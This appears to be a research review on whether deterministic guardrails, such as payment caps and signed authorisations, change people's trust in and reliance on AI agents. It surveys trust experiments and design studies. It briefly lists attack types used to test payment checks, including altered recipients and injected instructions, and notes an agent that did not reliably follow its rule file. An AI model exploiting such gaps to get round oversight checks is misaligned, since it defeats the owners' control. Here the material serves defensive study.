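Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied why people reject forecasting software that outperforms them. Their 288 participants predicted how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

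As long as people could adjust the model's forecasts, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many chose to use it. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose a model that they couldn't adjust, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. People who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors, mainly because more of them used the model.

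In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when 280 people predicted bicycle rentals. The share who chose the model rose from 51.1% to 73.9% when they could adjust its predictions. Graphs of how the model worked had no significant effect on that choice. This suggests that letting owners set a guardrail's limit may encourage use more than letting them read its rule.

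Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and point to widespread reliance on services such as online search and navigation. In earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people also chose the algorithm until they had seen it make mistakes. Control may therefore matter most after people have seen the algorithm fail.

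A guardrail limits the agent, but this doesn't necessarily give the user any control. A fixed rule from the vendor might reduce the user's control, for example by blocking a payment the user wants to make. Letting the user override every block would restore control but remove the guarantee. A compromise is to let the user choose any cap up to a company maximum of 500. The software would still enforce that maximum, and the forecasting experiments suggest that even a small choice can make people more willing to use a system.

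### Why failures count for more

Trust also changes with experience. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people each took 40 memory tests. In each test, they picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received a suggestion from a program, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the program on a slider from 0 to 100. Depending on the group, the program was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

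A correct suggestion raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, while a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points. One mistake lowered trust about as much as two to four correct suggestions raised it. Among people whose first choice was right, trust fell more when a wrong suggestion led them to the wrong answer (5.0 points) than when they ignored it (3.7 points).

If this pattern holds for agents, a visible block should lower the owner's trust in the assistant, but by less than a payment that goes wrong. The same block may raise trust in the guarded system. A silent guardrail would hide the mistake, so the owner would see a long run of successes and might trust the assistant more than it deserves. The research on contracts predicts that people will instead give the assistant less credit, but only when they know about the control.

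False blocks could be especially damaging to trust, because the owner notices every legitimate payment the guardrail blocks but may never hear about the bad ones it stops. However, trust may respond differently outside the laboratory, where feedback is rarely immediate. If the assistant leaks personal data, for example, the owner may find out months later or not at all.

### Proof and reassurance

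Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …*, distinguish two kinds of assurance. Hard assurances are structured evidence, such as a proof or a safety certificate, that a system meets its specifications. Soft assurances are features meant to affect users' trust and behaviour. The proof that the cap holds for every sequence of transfers is a hard assurance, while a message saying that 200 is left for Maria today is a soft one.

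A proof and an owner's trust can each exist without the other. Most owners will never read the proof, so its effect on their trust depends on how someone describes it. Telling them "Your money is safe" would mislead them, because the cap applies to each recipient separately.

Israelsen and Ahmed advise designers to aim for appropriate behaviour instead of a particular level of reported trust. They cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust, but their behaviour didn't match what they reported. Behaviour can also mislead, so a study of guardrails needs to measure both reported trust and behaviour.

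### Measuring trust

In a common trust questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, people rate 12 statements about an automated system, usually from 1 to 7. Yang and colleagues used a version of it after their memory tests. Five statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the automated decision aid." The other seven are mostly positive, for example that the system is dependable, is reliable or "provides security". To calculate the score, researchers reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

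A three-item short form keeps only the statements about confidence, reliability and trust. It is quick enough to repeat several times during an experiment, but it leaves out wariness and expected harm, which a guardrail might change. The full scale covers both, but someone who has just heard about a guardrail may agree more strongly that the system "provides security" without becoming more willing to depend on it.

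The choice of scale can affect how much trust a study measures. When the program was right 80% of the time, participants in Yang and colleagues' experiment averaged about 74 on the trust slider but 54 on the 12-item scale. It is therefore risky to compare a guarded agent in one study with an unguarded agent in another if the studies used different scales.

Researchers also have to specify what people are rating. A study of the small firm's assistant could ask every question twice, once about "the assistant" and once about "the assistant together with its payment checks". It could also ask whether the owner would let the assistant make payments with the checks switched off, which would show how much of the owner's trust depends on them.

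### Measuring reliance

Srinivasan and Thomason calculate two error rates from people's decisions:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / wrong advice received

under-reliance = correct advice rejected / correct advice received

They count only cases in which the person first reached a different answer. This suits a diagnosis, but an owner rarely works out each payment before reading the assistant's proposal, so a study of agents would usually count all proposals. It could also record whether the owner opens the invoice before approving a payment, how long the decision takes, and whether the owner eventually turns on automatic approval.

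Some proposals are hard to classify as right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that language models can produce partially correct or subjective answers. For example, an email might give Maria the right total but also mention a colleague's operation. If the owner deletes that sentence and sends the rest, they have neither fully accepted nor fully rejected the proposal, so researchers should record edits as well.

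These rates can mislead even when errors are clear. Suppose an assistant makes 100 proposals, 20 of them wrong, and the owner accepts 15 of the wrong ones. A guardrail then blocks 12 of the 20, and the owner becomes less watchful and accepts all 8 that remain.

| | No guardrail | Guardrail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong proposals by the assistant | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong proposals that reach the owner | 20 | 8 |
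| Wrong proposals the owner accepts | 15 | 8 |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 100% |

Over-reliance has risen from 75% to 100%, but the number of accepted errors has fallen from 15 to 8. If the owner had kept accepting 75% of wrong proposals, they would have accepted only 6. Blocking therefore prevented 9 errors, and the owner's reduced attention added 2.

A weaker guardrail could leave the owner worse off. If it blocked only 4 wrong proposals and the owner accepted the other 16, accepted errors would rise from 15 to 16.

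The seriousness of the errors matters too. Suppose the 12 blocked proposals are excessive payments and the other 8 are leaks of personal data. Without the guardrail, an owner who accepts 75% of each lets through nine excessive payments and six leaks. With the guardrail, the owner lets through no excessive payments but all eight leaks. If one leak does more than 4.5 times as much damage as one excessive payment, the guardrail increases total damage even though it reduces the number of errors from 15 to 8.

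Over-reliance can also reach 100% even if the owner is as attentive as before. This would happen if the five errors the owner originally caught were all excessive payments. The guardrail would then block those five and seven others, leaving eight errors the owner would have missed anyway. To distinguish this from complacency, researchers have to compare how often people catch the same eight errors with and without the guardrail.

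### An experiment that separates protection from belief

A guardrail can affect people by changing what the agent does or by changing what they believe about it. Comparing a guarded assistant with an unguarded one mixes the two effects if only the users of the guarded assistant know about the guardrail. An experiment can separate them by varying the guardrail and the information independently, with participants assigned at random to four groups:

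| | Participants hear nothing about a guardrail | Participants hear that a guardrail is active |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail off | Neither protection nor belief | Belief alone |
| Guardrail on | Protection alone | Protection and belief |

Participants could play the owner of the small firm and review 40 proposed payments and emails. Their bonus would shrink with each wrong proposal that took effect, so they would have something to lose. Some errors would exceed the cap, and others, such as a payment to the wrong Maria, would not be covered by the guardrail's rules. Everyone would receive proposals from the same recorded set, because a live agent might behave differently for each person.

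If Y is the average result for a group, with the first subscript showing whether the guardrail is on (1) or off (0) and the second whether people hear about it, then

effect of protection alone = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀

effect of belief alone = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

interaction = (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀)

The interaction shows whether protection has a different effect on people who know about it. The experiment would measure four results:

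- **Trust in the guarded system.** If structural assurance works as McKnight expects, hearing about the guardrail should raise this trust even when the guardrail is off.
- **Trust in the agent.** If people credit good conduct to the control, those who hear about an active guardrail should rate the assistant lower than those who see the same good record without an explanation.
- **Reliance.** The researchers would record how many correct and incorrect proposals people accept, because greater acceptance is useful only if it doesn't also let through more harm.
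- **Detection of errors outside the rules.** If the guardrail makes people complacent, those who hear about it should catch fewer payments to the wrong Maria.

A message such as "payment blocked" would reveal the guardrail to participants who are not supposed to know about it. To avoid this, the software could replace each blocked proposal with a permitted one in both guarded groups. The experiment would then measure the effect of describing the guardrail at the start, and two more groups could test the effect of visible block messages.

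Participants in the four groups can't change anything, so comparing the groups doesn't test the prediction about control. Researchers could test it by letting half of each group choose the cap within a narrow range. They could also announce near the end that they were switching the guardrail off and see whether the participants who lose it become more cautious than those who never had one, as Malhotra and Murnighan's players did.

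Participants must also notice and understand the description. Bohlen and colleagues had people type a sentence summarising the rules of their condition, and McKnight's experiment with seals asked students afterwards what they had seen. A guardrail study should do both, because a null result is hard to interpret if half the participants missed the description.

Testing the interaction requires a large sample. In Bohlen and colleagues' study, about 90 people faced each version of the choice to use the model, which is enough to detect a difference of roughly 20 percentage points most of the time. Detecting an interaction of that size would take about four times as many people in total, or about 720, if each person gave one yes-or-no answer. Collecting several decisions from each person would reduce that number somewhat.

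### Telling people about a guardrail that isn't there

The researchers have to lie to one group to measure the effect of belief alone. Srinivasan and Thomason used a mild deception when they displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds while the AI did no extra reasoning. The message didn't improve people's decisions. A false promise of protection is more serious because it may lead people to approve payments they would otherwise have stopped.

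Ethics codes for psychologists generally allow deception only when no honest method would work, so researchers should first look for one. If they do deceive participants, they should get an ethics board's approval beforehand and tell participants the truth as soon as the session ends. In a laboratory game, the worst result is a smaller bonus, and the researchers can repay the difference. A company that ran the same test on customers' real accounts would be deceiving them about a danger to their money.

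Researchers could study some of the questions without deceiving participants. Every participant would have an active guardrail, and every error in the recorded proposals would fall outside its rules, so it would never block anything. The researchers would truthfully describe the guardrail and its limits to half of the participants and not mention it to the rest. Both groups would see the assistant behave the same way, so any difference in trust or in the errors they caught would come from the description. This design can't show what happens when a guardrail misses errors that people were told it would block, but researchers could study that through records of real faults.

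## Design science studies that build an agent and ask its users

Researchers need a finished assistant before they can switch a guardrail on for some people and off for others, and design science research can produce one. In 2026, several groups used this method to design language-model agents for offices, laboratories and payment systems, and some asked people about the result. But none of the studies that interviewed users compared the same agent with and without its fixed rules, so they are better at explaining why people trust or distrust an agent than at measuring what a guardrail adds.

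### What counts as success

Hevner and colleagues gave design science its standard form in information systems research in 2004. A study succeeds if it shows that its artefact, such as a program or a procedure, is useful for a real organisational problem. Peffers and colleagues (2007) divided the work into six steps: identify the problem, define the objectives, design and build the artefact, demonstrate it, evaluate it and communicate the results.

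Researchers usually repeat the steps. *From Overload to Insights* (Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps scientists analyse data from European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany. The team's first prototype wrote code that called library functions incorrectly. They concluded that the second one should test its own code and ask for a person's approval before running anything on the facility's computers.

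Evaluations range from tests on invented data to months of real use. FEDS, a framework by Venable and colleagues, distinguishes artificial evaluation, such as running the small firm's assistant on 50 invented payments, from naturalistic evaluation, such as letting the owner use it for real payments for a month. In *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026) use this kind of staging to derive a practical rule that a claim should be no stronger than the evaluation behind it. Tests on invented data can justify a pilot, but a claim that the system improves people's work requires testing it with people doing that work.

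Research through Design, a related method from human-computer interaction, has a different criterion for success. *Fostering Appropriate Trust in Agentic Chatbots for Enterprise Use* (Adolfsson, 2026) follows a 2007 paper by Zimmerman and colleagues in treating the artefact as a step towards understanding the problem. A chatbot that users dislike can be a good result if building and testing it reveals why they dislike it. In design science, the same chatbot would have failed its requirements, although the researchers could still learn from it.

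Neither method requires a comparison with a version that lacks the safeguard, so a study can meet its own criteria without providing evidence of the safeguard's effect.

### A personnel chatbot that declines to guess

Axetorn and colleagues built their personnel chatbot in two cycles with a large multinational company. In the first, they interviewed six employees for about an hour each to find out what trust would depend on. All six put reliability first. One said that a wrong answer about remaining vacation days might stop them using the chatbot. The same person expected to rate their trust at 8 or 9 out of 10 if the answers named their sources.

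Five of the company's AI experts then joined a two-day workshop, where they agreed that no answer is better than a wrong one. They also discussed guardrails that filter a model's inputs and outputs, but left these for later because security rules differ so much between organisations. The safeguards in the finished chatbot therefore mostly concern the accuracy of its answers. It doesn't carry out any transactions that a guardrail could block.

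The second cycle produced a chatbot with two parts. One answers questions about company policy. A search retrieves the six passages most similar to the question, and an LLM scores each for relevance from 0 to 1. Ordinary code discards those that score below 0.6. If none remain, the chatbot replies that it doesn't have enough information. Otherwise, an LLM writes an answer from the remaining passages, and a separate LLM call checks it against five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it cites its sources. The chatbot revises an answer that fails, up to three times.

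The other part answers questions about the employee's own record, such as "Who is my manager?" An LLM identifies the fields needed to answer the question, ordinary code reads them from a data file, and an LLM puts the values into a sentence.

The deterministic elements are the 0.6 cut-off with its refusal, the limit of three revisions and the lookup of employee records. Only the cut-off resembles a guardrail, and it depends on a score from the LLM. If the LLM scores the same passage 0.62 one day and 0.58 the next, the fixed rule will keep it the first time and discard it the second.

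The researchers ran the chatbot 2,860 times on 14 invented policy documents and a public dataset of fictional employees. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers. The abstract reports scores of at least 0.86 on "trust-aligned metrics", but the detailed results for policy questions vary more than that:

| Average score per question, from 0 to 1 | 10 simple questions | The same 10 with rewordings | 7 broader questions |
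|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The answer addresses the question | 0.86–1.00 | 0.65–0.98 | 0.92–0.99 |
| The answer matches the retrieved passages | 0.82–1.00 | 0.81–0.99 | 0.88–0.98 |
| The retrieved passages are relevant | 0.28–0.74 | 0.33–0.65 | 0.35–0.92 |

The 0.86 matches the lowest score for addressing a simple question, which was for "How many vacation days do I get?" That question's score fell to 0.65 when rewordings were included. The rewordings were ordinary questions rather than attacks, although the abstract calls this part of the test adversarial robustness. On employee records, the chatbot scored at least 0.97 on all 11 standard questions. It scored 0.64 when asked for a monthly salary, because it sometimes gave the annual figure without saying that the monthly one was missing.

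All of these scores measure answer quality. For one of them, GPT-4.1 sometimes deducted points when an answer named its source, because it counted the citation as irrelevant, although several interviewees said they valued citations. The scores also leave out the six questions that the documents couldn't answer, which were the only ones that tested whether the agent would refuse.

To gather evidence about trust itself, the researchers returned to their interviewees. The abstract reports interviews with 11 people after they had tried the chatbot, 9 of whom considered it ready for deployment. According to the body of the article, however, 11 is the number of people in the whole study, six employees and five experts, and only five employees took part in the final interviews. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each employee watched a demonstration with sample questions, the chatbot's answers and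 the correct answers, then commented on the chatbot's reliability, assuming that security was adequate. Four of the five said they would use such a tool if it stayed accurate. The fifth wanted more development and testing, and the researchers also conclude that the chatbot needs both before real use.

All five approved of the refusals, as long as the chatbot made its limits clear. This is the study's most direct evidence that a fixed rule can support trust, although the participants were only watching a demonstration and had nothing at stake. But one participant said that human personnel staff sometimes make exceptions to a policy, so a chatbot that always applies it strictly might seem biased by comparison.

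The design can't isolate the effect of the cut-off. Participants judged one complete chatbot that had citations, a checking model and refusals, and they saw the right answers beside its own. Axetorn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test design choices separately. They could have run every question again with the cut-off at zero, so that the chatbot answered from any passage, however irrelevant. Comparing the two sets of answers would have shown how many errors the cut-off prevented and how many good answers it blocked. Giving each set to different employees would have shown whether the cut-off affected their trust.

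### Moving the arithmetic into code

Adolfsson built a chatbot for Flowpass, an online service that companies use to rent out and book office space. Administrators could ask it, for example, how much people had used a workspace last month. Two administrators took part in the study, a receptionist at a shared office and a workplace strategist at a car company.

In the first version, the model received lists of bookings and did the counting itself. It got totals wrong and misidentified who had booked the most workspaces. Adolfsson then had code select the relevant bookings and the model pass their ID numbers to a second piece of code, which did the calculation. This worked on the small amount of data used in development, but screenshots from one of the two participants showed that with a real customer's data, the list of numbers became so long that the model timed out. In the final version,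 a single piece of code selects the bookings, does the calculation and returns a short result, which the model only puts into words.

Such code produces an answer instead of checking an action, so it isn't a guardrail. But the study is still relevant to the hope that people will trust an agent more if its critical steps are deterministic.

The receptionist was the only participant in the final test. After trying the chatbot, they rated it 2 out of 7 for confidence, 3 for reliability and 2 for trust on the three-item trust scale.

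Many of the failures came from the deterministic code. Adolfsson sorted the chatbot's mistakes into categories, with 35 entries in all. In seven, a bug in single-day searches made the chatbot report no bookings when there were some. Another seven came from other faults in the code, such as a search that could find only people who had made a booking in the past month. In six more, the code worked correctly but received the wrong filters. The categories may overlap, so these counts don't give an error rate.

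The single-day bug appeared every time because the code was deterministic, so the receptionist could easily catch it by checking the bookings page. Other errors were harder to notice. The receptionist recognised one wrong name only because they happened to know the person. The chatbot also reported that a workspace was in use more than 100% of the time and defended its method. An actual guardrail, even a simple range check, would have blocked that impossible percentage.

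The receptionist's low trust scores were reasonable because the chatbot had just failed at easy tasks. A more persuasive interface would only have made that trust less well calibrated. The chatbot did get some complex statistics right, but the receptionist had no quick way to check them, so these successes did little to raise the receptionist's trust. The receptionist suggested building trust with questions whose answers a user can verify in one or two clicks. Adolfsson compares this early stage to a teacher correcting a pupil's homework.

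The study can't show whether moving the arithmetic into code raised or lowered trust. In the first round, Adolfsson largely skipped the planned questionnaire to let the conversation flow, so there are no earlier scores for comparison. The only scores come from one person in one session.

### Studies that test the mechanism

Several of the 2026 studies examine the safeguard without asking anyone to use it. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, separate a model's proposal from the permission to carry it out. The agent fills in a structured proposal that states the amount, the recipient, the payment route and the mandate under which it is acting. Independent code checks the proposal against the current policy. If it passes, the code issues a signed permission, and the software that makes the payment checks that permission again. For a proposal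 I at time t with permission τ, the rule is:

execute(I, t) if and only if τ is genuine, τ matches h(I), t is before τ's expiry, and nobody has used τ before

Here h(I) is a hash of the proposal, which changes if anyone alters the proposal. Suppose the check approves a payment of 300 to Maria, and an attacker replaces her account number before the request reaches the bank. The altered proposal has a different hash, so the permission doesn't match it and the payment doesn't go out.

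Gong and colleagues tested this design against two weaker ones with 36 invented attacks. An agent with direct access to payments let all 36 through. A design that checked proposals beforehand, but didn't tie its approval to the final payment, let 20 through. It stopped excessive amounts and missing approvals, but not altered recipients, changed payment routes, repeated payments, outdated policies or injected instructions. The full design stopped all 36, and all three designs accepted the eight valid requests.

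The test involved no language model and no people, so it measured neither trust nor how often an agent would make such proposals. Gong and colleagues wrote the attacks and all three designs themselves. They note that a rate of exactly zero is expected when a mandatory check targets the attack. The comparison is still useful because it identifies a specific weakness, the gap between checking an action and executing it.

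The same gap can open over time without an attacker. In *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, Sfiris (2026) considers a shopping agent that gets approval for a purchase before the price changes or the item sells out. The proposed software stores a hash of each fact behind an approval and checks it against the current facts before the purchase goes through. In seven scenarios, a relevant fact changed after the software approved an action, and each time the software blocked the action and required a new decision. In an eighth, a data object would have returned a different value on a second read, but the software read it only once, so the action stayed blocked.

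Sfiris also switched off five safeguards one at a time. When the comparison of facts was off, an outdated approval went through. Switching off each of the other four also caused the failure Sfiris had predicted, which the complete software prevented. These tests isolate the effect of each safeguard, which Axetorn and colleagues' evaluation could not do. But Sfiris designed each test case around the safeguard being tested, and no shoppers took part. The study did not measure human trust, although its title includes the word "trustworthy".

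De La Cruz and colleagues designed a system for security analysts, who search company records for signs of an attack. An AI model proposes a search, and separate software checks it against approved templates, access rights and limits on the time range and number of results. The software can approve, change or reject the search, or refer it to a person. The searches can't alter data, but a careless one could expose private information or cost a lot of money.

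The paper contributes a design and a plan for evaluating it, and does not claim that analysts have adopted the system. The plan includes asking analysts how useful the system is, recording which of its suggestions they accept and watching for overreliance, so carrying it out would produce evidence about reliance.

In *Governing Agentic AI in Enterprise Workflows*, Mutale, Kumar and Sivasubramaniam (2026) compare five ways of combining an agent's autonomy, its teamwork with people and its guardrails. They list "appropriate reliance" among the outcomes, but they don't explain in the abstract how they measured it or whether people took part. Their guardrails use machine learning, so even a clear effect on reliance would not be evidence about deterministic rules.

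At European XFEL, Fuchs and colleagues held 13 one-hour sessions in which staff tried the second prototype of the agent on their own data-analysis problems. Participants were willing to rely on it when it cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. This finding comes from the researchers' account of the sessions, in which they did not use a trust scale.

The sessions also showed the limits of written instructions. The researchers had given the agent a file of rules, such as one against running code in its internal test environment, which had no access to the facility's data. How well the agent followed the rules varied with the model, its settings and the exact wording. Fuchs and colleagues therefore recommend hooks, pieces of code that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. The tool they had chosen didn't support hooks at the time, so they couldn't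 test whether hooks would make the agent more reliable or change how much the staff trusted it.

### Controls that code can't take over

Gong and colleagues also divide financial controls into three classes, according to how much of the work software can do. They reached the division by argument and don't estimate how many controls fall into each class. They developed it for blockchains, which are shared records of transactions that can enforce rules in code, but it applies equally well to the small firm's assistant:

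| Class | What software can do | Examples from finance | Example from the small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodable | Enforce the rule | A required number of approvals, a waiting period before a limit rises | Stop transfers above the daily cap |
| Attestable | Check who vouched for a fact, and when | Delivery of a service, the truth of a document | Record Maria's signed statement that she did the August work |
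| Human | Pass the question to a person and record the answer | Whether a limit is sensible, whether an approver understood the request | Decide whether 500 is the right cap |

The attestable class is the easiest to misread. Software can verify that Maria signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that she did the work. An owner who sees "work confirmed" beside a payment may assume the software checked more than a signature. "Maria states that the work is complete" would be more accurate and would show the owner what is left to check.

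Even a control that can be written in code depends on people. Code can require two people to approve a higher cap, but it can't check whether either of them read the request. Gong and colleagues examined public records of 1,193 small blockchain payments to find a similar limit on what can be checked. The records showed who paid whom, how much and under what time limit, but not whether an organisation had authorised the payment or whether the buyer received anything in return.

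### Small samples and designers as judges

These studies have only a handful of participants, and the designers judge their own work, so they prove little about how common an opinion is. Four of Axetorn and colleagues' five interviewees said they would use the chatbot. Even if those five were a random sample of employees, the true share could be anywhere between about 28% and 99%. They weren't a random sample, because a supervisor at the company had recommended people likely to have useful things to say.

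Other claims need far fewer people. A single counterexample can refute a general statement, and the receptionist's scores refute the idea that moving calculations into fixed code is enough to earn a user's trust. Small studies are also good at finding common faults. If a fault affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n independent participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With five participants, a fault that affects 30% of users has an 83% chance of appearing at least once, while one that affects 5% has only a 23% chance. A few sessions can therefore reveal that a chatbot fails on ordinary questions, but they are likely to miss the rare, serious errors that guardrails are often meant to stop.

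Designers have reason to want their system to work, so their favourable findings deserve more doubt than their unfavourable ones. Adolfsson gained nothing by reporting a trust score of 2, nor did Fuchs and colleagues by reporting that their own instructions were unreliable. The praise for the personnel chatbot is weaker evidence, because the team that built it also ran the evaluation and interpreted the replies, and polite participants may hold back criticism. At European XFEL, two managers who had helped define the project also took part in the sessions and co-authored the paper. Fuchs and colleagues disclose this and add that neither manager was closely involved in building the prototype.

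The tests designers choose can also mislead them. Adolfsson had checked the Flowpass chatbot mostly with a small set of prompts phrased as a developer would phrase them, and the receptionist's questions exposed bugs that those prompts had missed. Adolfsson adds that developers get used to a system's quirks and are more patient with its delays than a new user would be. Having even one outsider test the system can correct for some of these biases.

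Bias matters less when other people can repeat the test. Sfiris published the software, so anyone can run the eight scenarios and see whether it blocks the outdated approvals. But the designer still decides which cases to include. Gong and colleagues, for example, list stolen keys and a compromised control system among the dangers they left out.

The Flowpass chatbot would suit a follow-up study by an independent researcher. Once the bugs are fixed, half of a new group of administrators could use a version in which code does the arithmetic, and the other half a version in which the model does it. Both groups would ask the same questions and fill in the same three-item scale. The researcher could also count how many wrong answers each group accepted.

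## Experiments comparing rule-based, LLM-based and safety-filtered systems

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to use the same LLM agent with or without a deterministic guardrail and then measured their trust. Nobody seems to have run the four-group experiment outlined earlier either. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies that compare rule-based systems with language models, or that put a safety filter around something other than an LLM.

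A few studies have run parts of the missing experiment. Olieslagers and colleagues tested one assistant with and without guardrails, but only with a simulated user. They read every violation their graders had flagged and counted five clear harms in 173 trap runs without guardrails and none in 172 runs with them. This suggests the guardrails made the assistant safer, but chance could also explain the difference.

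In *Safety with Agency* (2025), 83 people drove in a racing simulator with no safety filter, a conventional one, or a smoother one designed to change their inputs as little as possible. The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance, to keep expectations the same across groups. The filters corrected the participants' own driving, and the study's hypotheses concern safety, comfort, satisfaction and the sense of control, not trust in an AI driver.

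Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, tested whether a privacy assurance and a warning about a chatbot's professional limits affected students' judgements of it. They varied only the messages students read, not what the chatbot could do.

### A planner that is always right

Rules might raise trust simply by making a system right more often. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that had to carry balls between rooms. Some plans came from a classical planner, a program that searches possible sequences of actions and returns a shortest correct one. Others came from GPT-4o. One version of the LLM planner included explanations, and another let participants choose a step from which the LLM would rewrite the plan.

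Each participant saw two plans from every planner, with the planners in random order. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 when they first saw a plan, and again after feedback. For the classical planner and the basic LLM, the feedback was whether the plan was correct. For the third planner it also included the explanation, and for the fourth it was the rewritten plan. Participants earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones.

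| Planner | Plans that were correct | Trust before feedback | Trust after feedback | Correct judgements, out of 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classical | 100% | 5.68 | 6.27 | 1.76 |
| LLM | 50% | 3.97 | 3.85 | 1.52 |
| LLM with explanation | 50% | Similar to LLM | Similar to LLM | 1.76 |
| LLM with rewriting | 50% | 4.12 | 4.45 | 1.38 |

Participants trusted the classical planner more than the basic LLM, by 1.7 points before feedback and 2.4 points after it, or about 0.9 and 1.4 standard deviations. Both differences are large and statistically significant. But the researchers chose the plans so that the classical planner was always right and the LLM was right half the time, and the trust questionnaire identified the planners only by letters such as "Planner A". The result is good evidence that people trust an accurate planner, but showing that they prefer a deterministic one would require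 an LLM planner with equally accurate plans.

The scoring of participants' plan judgments also favours the classical planner, because a participant who accepted every plan without reading it would have scored 2 out of 2 with that planner and 1 out of 2 with the basic LLM. Even so, the difference in scores (1.76 versus 1.52) wasn't statistically significant.

Explanations significantly raised the LLM's score, from 1.52 to 1.76, but had no significant effect on trust. Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations help people evaluate plans, but the score may have risen because the explanations gave participants the answer. With the basic LLM, participants accepted or rejected a plan before learning whether it was correct. With explanations, they decided after reading something like "This plan is wrong because the robot misses the steps of moving ball4". The researchers also wrote the explanations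 by hand, so an LLM's own explanations could be less accurate.

Letting people choose where to rewrite the plan seemed to raise trust and worsen judgement, but neither change was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed a revised plan was better, although the same fallible model had written it. Having some control may have led participants to trust a model that was no more reliable than before, whereas in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues it led people to use a model that outperformed them.

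A guardrail could raise trust as the classical planner did if the owner sees fewer wrong results. But the classical planner replaced the LLM and produced a correct plan every time, while a guardrail often only stops a wrong action. If a check had rejected the LLM's wrong plans, participants would have seen correct plans mixed with rejections. The experiment did not measure how much they would have trusted that combination.

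### Scripted and generative chatbots

With chatbots, the rule-based system is often the less capable one. Zylowski, Sautchuk-Patricio and colleagues (2024), in *User Study on the Trustworthiness, Usability and Explainability*, randomly gave 114 German pupils, aged 14 to 17, one of three career advisers:

- A form asked fixed questions and moved the pupil along with buttons.
- An intent-based chatbot used a trained model to match each message to a list of expected requests, then chose a prewritten reply.
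- An LLM-based chatbot wrote its own questions and replies.

All three built a profile of the pupil and used it in the same way to suggest occupations, so they differed mainly in how they gathered the information.

On a trust scale from 1 to 5, the LLM-based chatbot averaged 3.65, the form 3.48 and the intent-based chatbot 3.32. The paper reports a significant difference only between the two chatbots, of 0.33 points or about 0.4 standard deviations. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. With groups of this size, the reported t value of 2.13 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. The researchers say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but the usual correction for three comparisons requires a p-value below 0.017.

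The form was the most rigid of the three, yet pupils trusted it about as much as the others, so a fixed script doesn't seem to reduce trust by itself. Pupils could write freely to the intent-based chatbot, but it could respond only to requests its designers had expected. This may have been more frustrating than a form that never offered a conversation. Zylowski and colleagues also suspect that ChatGPT has raised people's expectations of anything that looks like a chat.

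Pupils spent about 15 minutes with the LLM-based chatbot and 8 minutes with the intent-based one, and the messages they wrote to the LLM-based chatbot were more than twice as long. Among its users, trust correlated most strongly with the feeling that the conversation was private and secure (a correlation of 0.65). A guardrail on personal data might strengthen that feeling, but the correlation can't show whether this would raise trust.

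The master's thesis *The Influence of Chatbots on Consumer Behavior* (Neves, 2024) found a larger difference in trust among 199 adults who shop online. Each was randomly assigned to encounter either a scripted or a generative shop chatbot. Average trust was 3.73 out of 7 for the scripted chatbot and 4.63 for the generative one, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (p < 0.001). Some test statistics in the thesis seem to be in the wrong rows of their table. The one given for trust fits a different pair of averages, 3.82 and 5.02, so the actual difference may be 1.2 points instead of 0.9. Either difference would be statistically significant.

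Participants also thought that the generative chatbot understood them much better, rating it 5.82 out of 7 compared with 4.23 for the scripted one. The scripted chatbot often didn't seem to understand its customers, which may explain the difference in trust. To measure trust, Neves asked participants, for instance, whether the chatbot could provide good products and services, but not whether they would let it spend their money.

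A longer trial found little difference in how users felt. In *Safety and User Experience*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) gave each of 160 adults one of two versions of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, to use for two weeks. One version followed rules, and the other used an LLM with guardrails. The guardrails included trained classifiers for off-topic messages and harmful content, and ordinary code that checked each reply's format and searched it for banned words. The researchers worked for Woebot's maker.

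Satisfaction averaged 24.0 with the rule-based version and 23.5 with the guarded LLM, on a scale from 8 to 32. Both groups rated their bond with the chatbot 3.9 out of 5 at the end. The LLM was much better at understanding people's problems. Users confirmed its description of their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based version. The researchers reviewed all 2,207 of the LLM's replies and found none that broke the rules they had set, such as not giving a diagnosis.

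The trial had no trust scale and wasn't powered to test for statistical differences. It also lacked a group that used the LLM without guardrails, so the similar ratings can't show what the guardrails contributed. Only 34% of people with the rule-based version correctly identified which version they had, and people who can't tell that a system follows rules are unlikely to trust it more for that reason.

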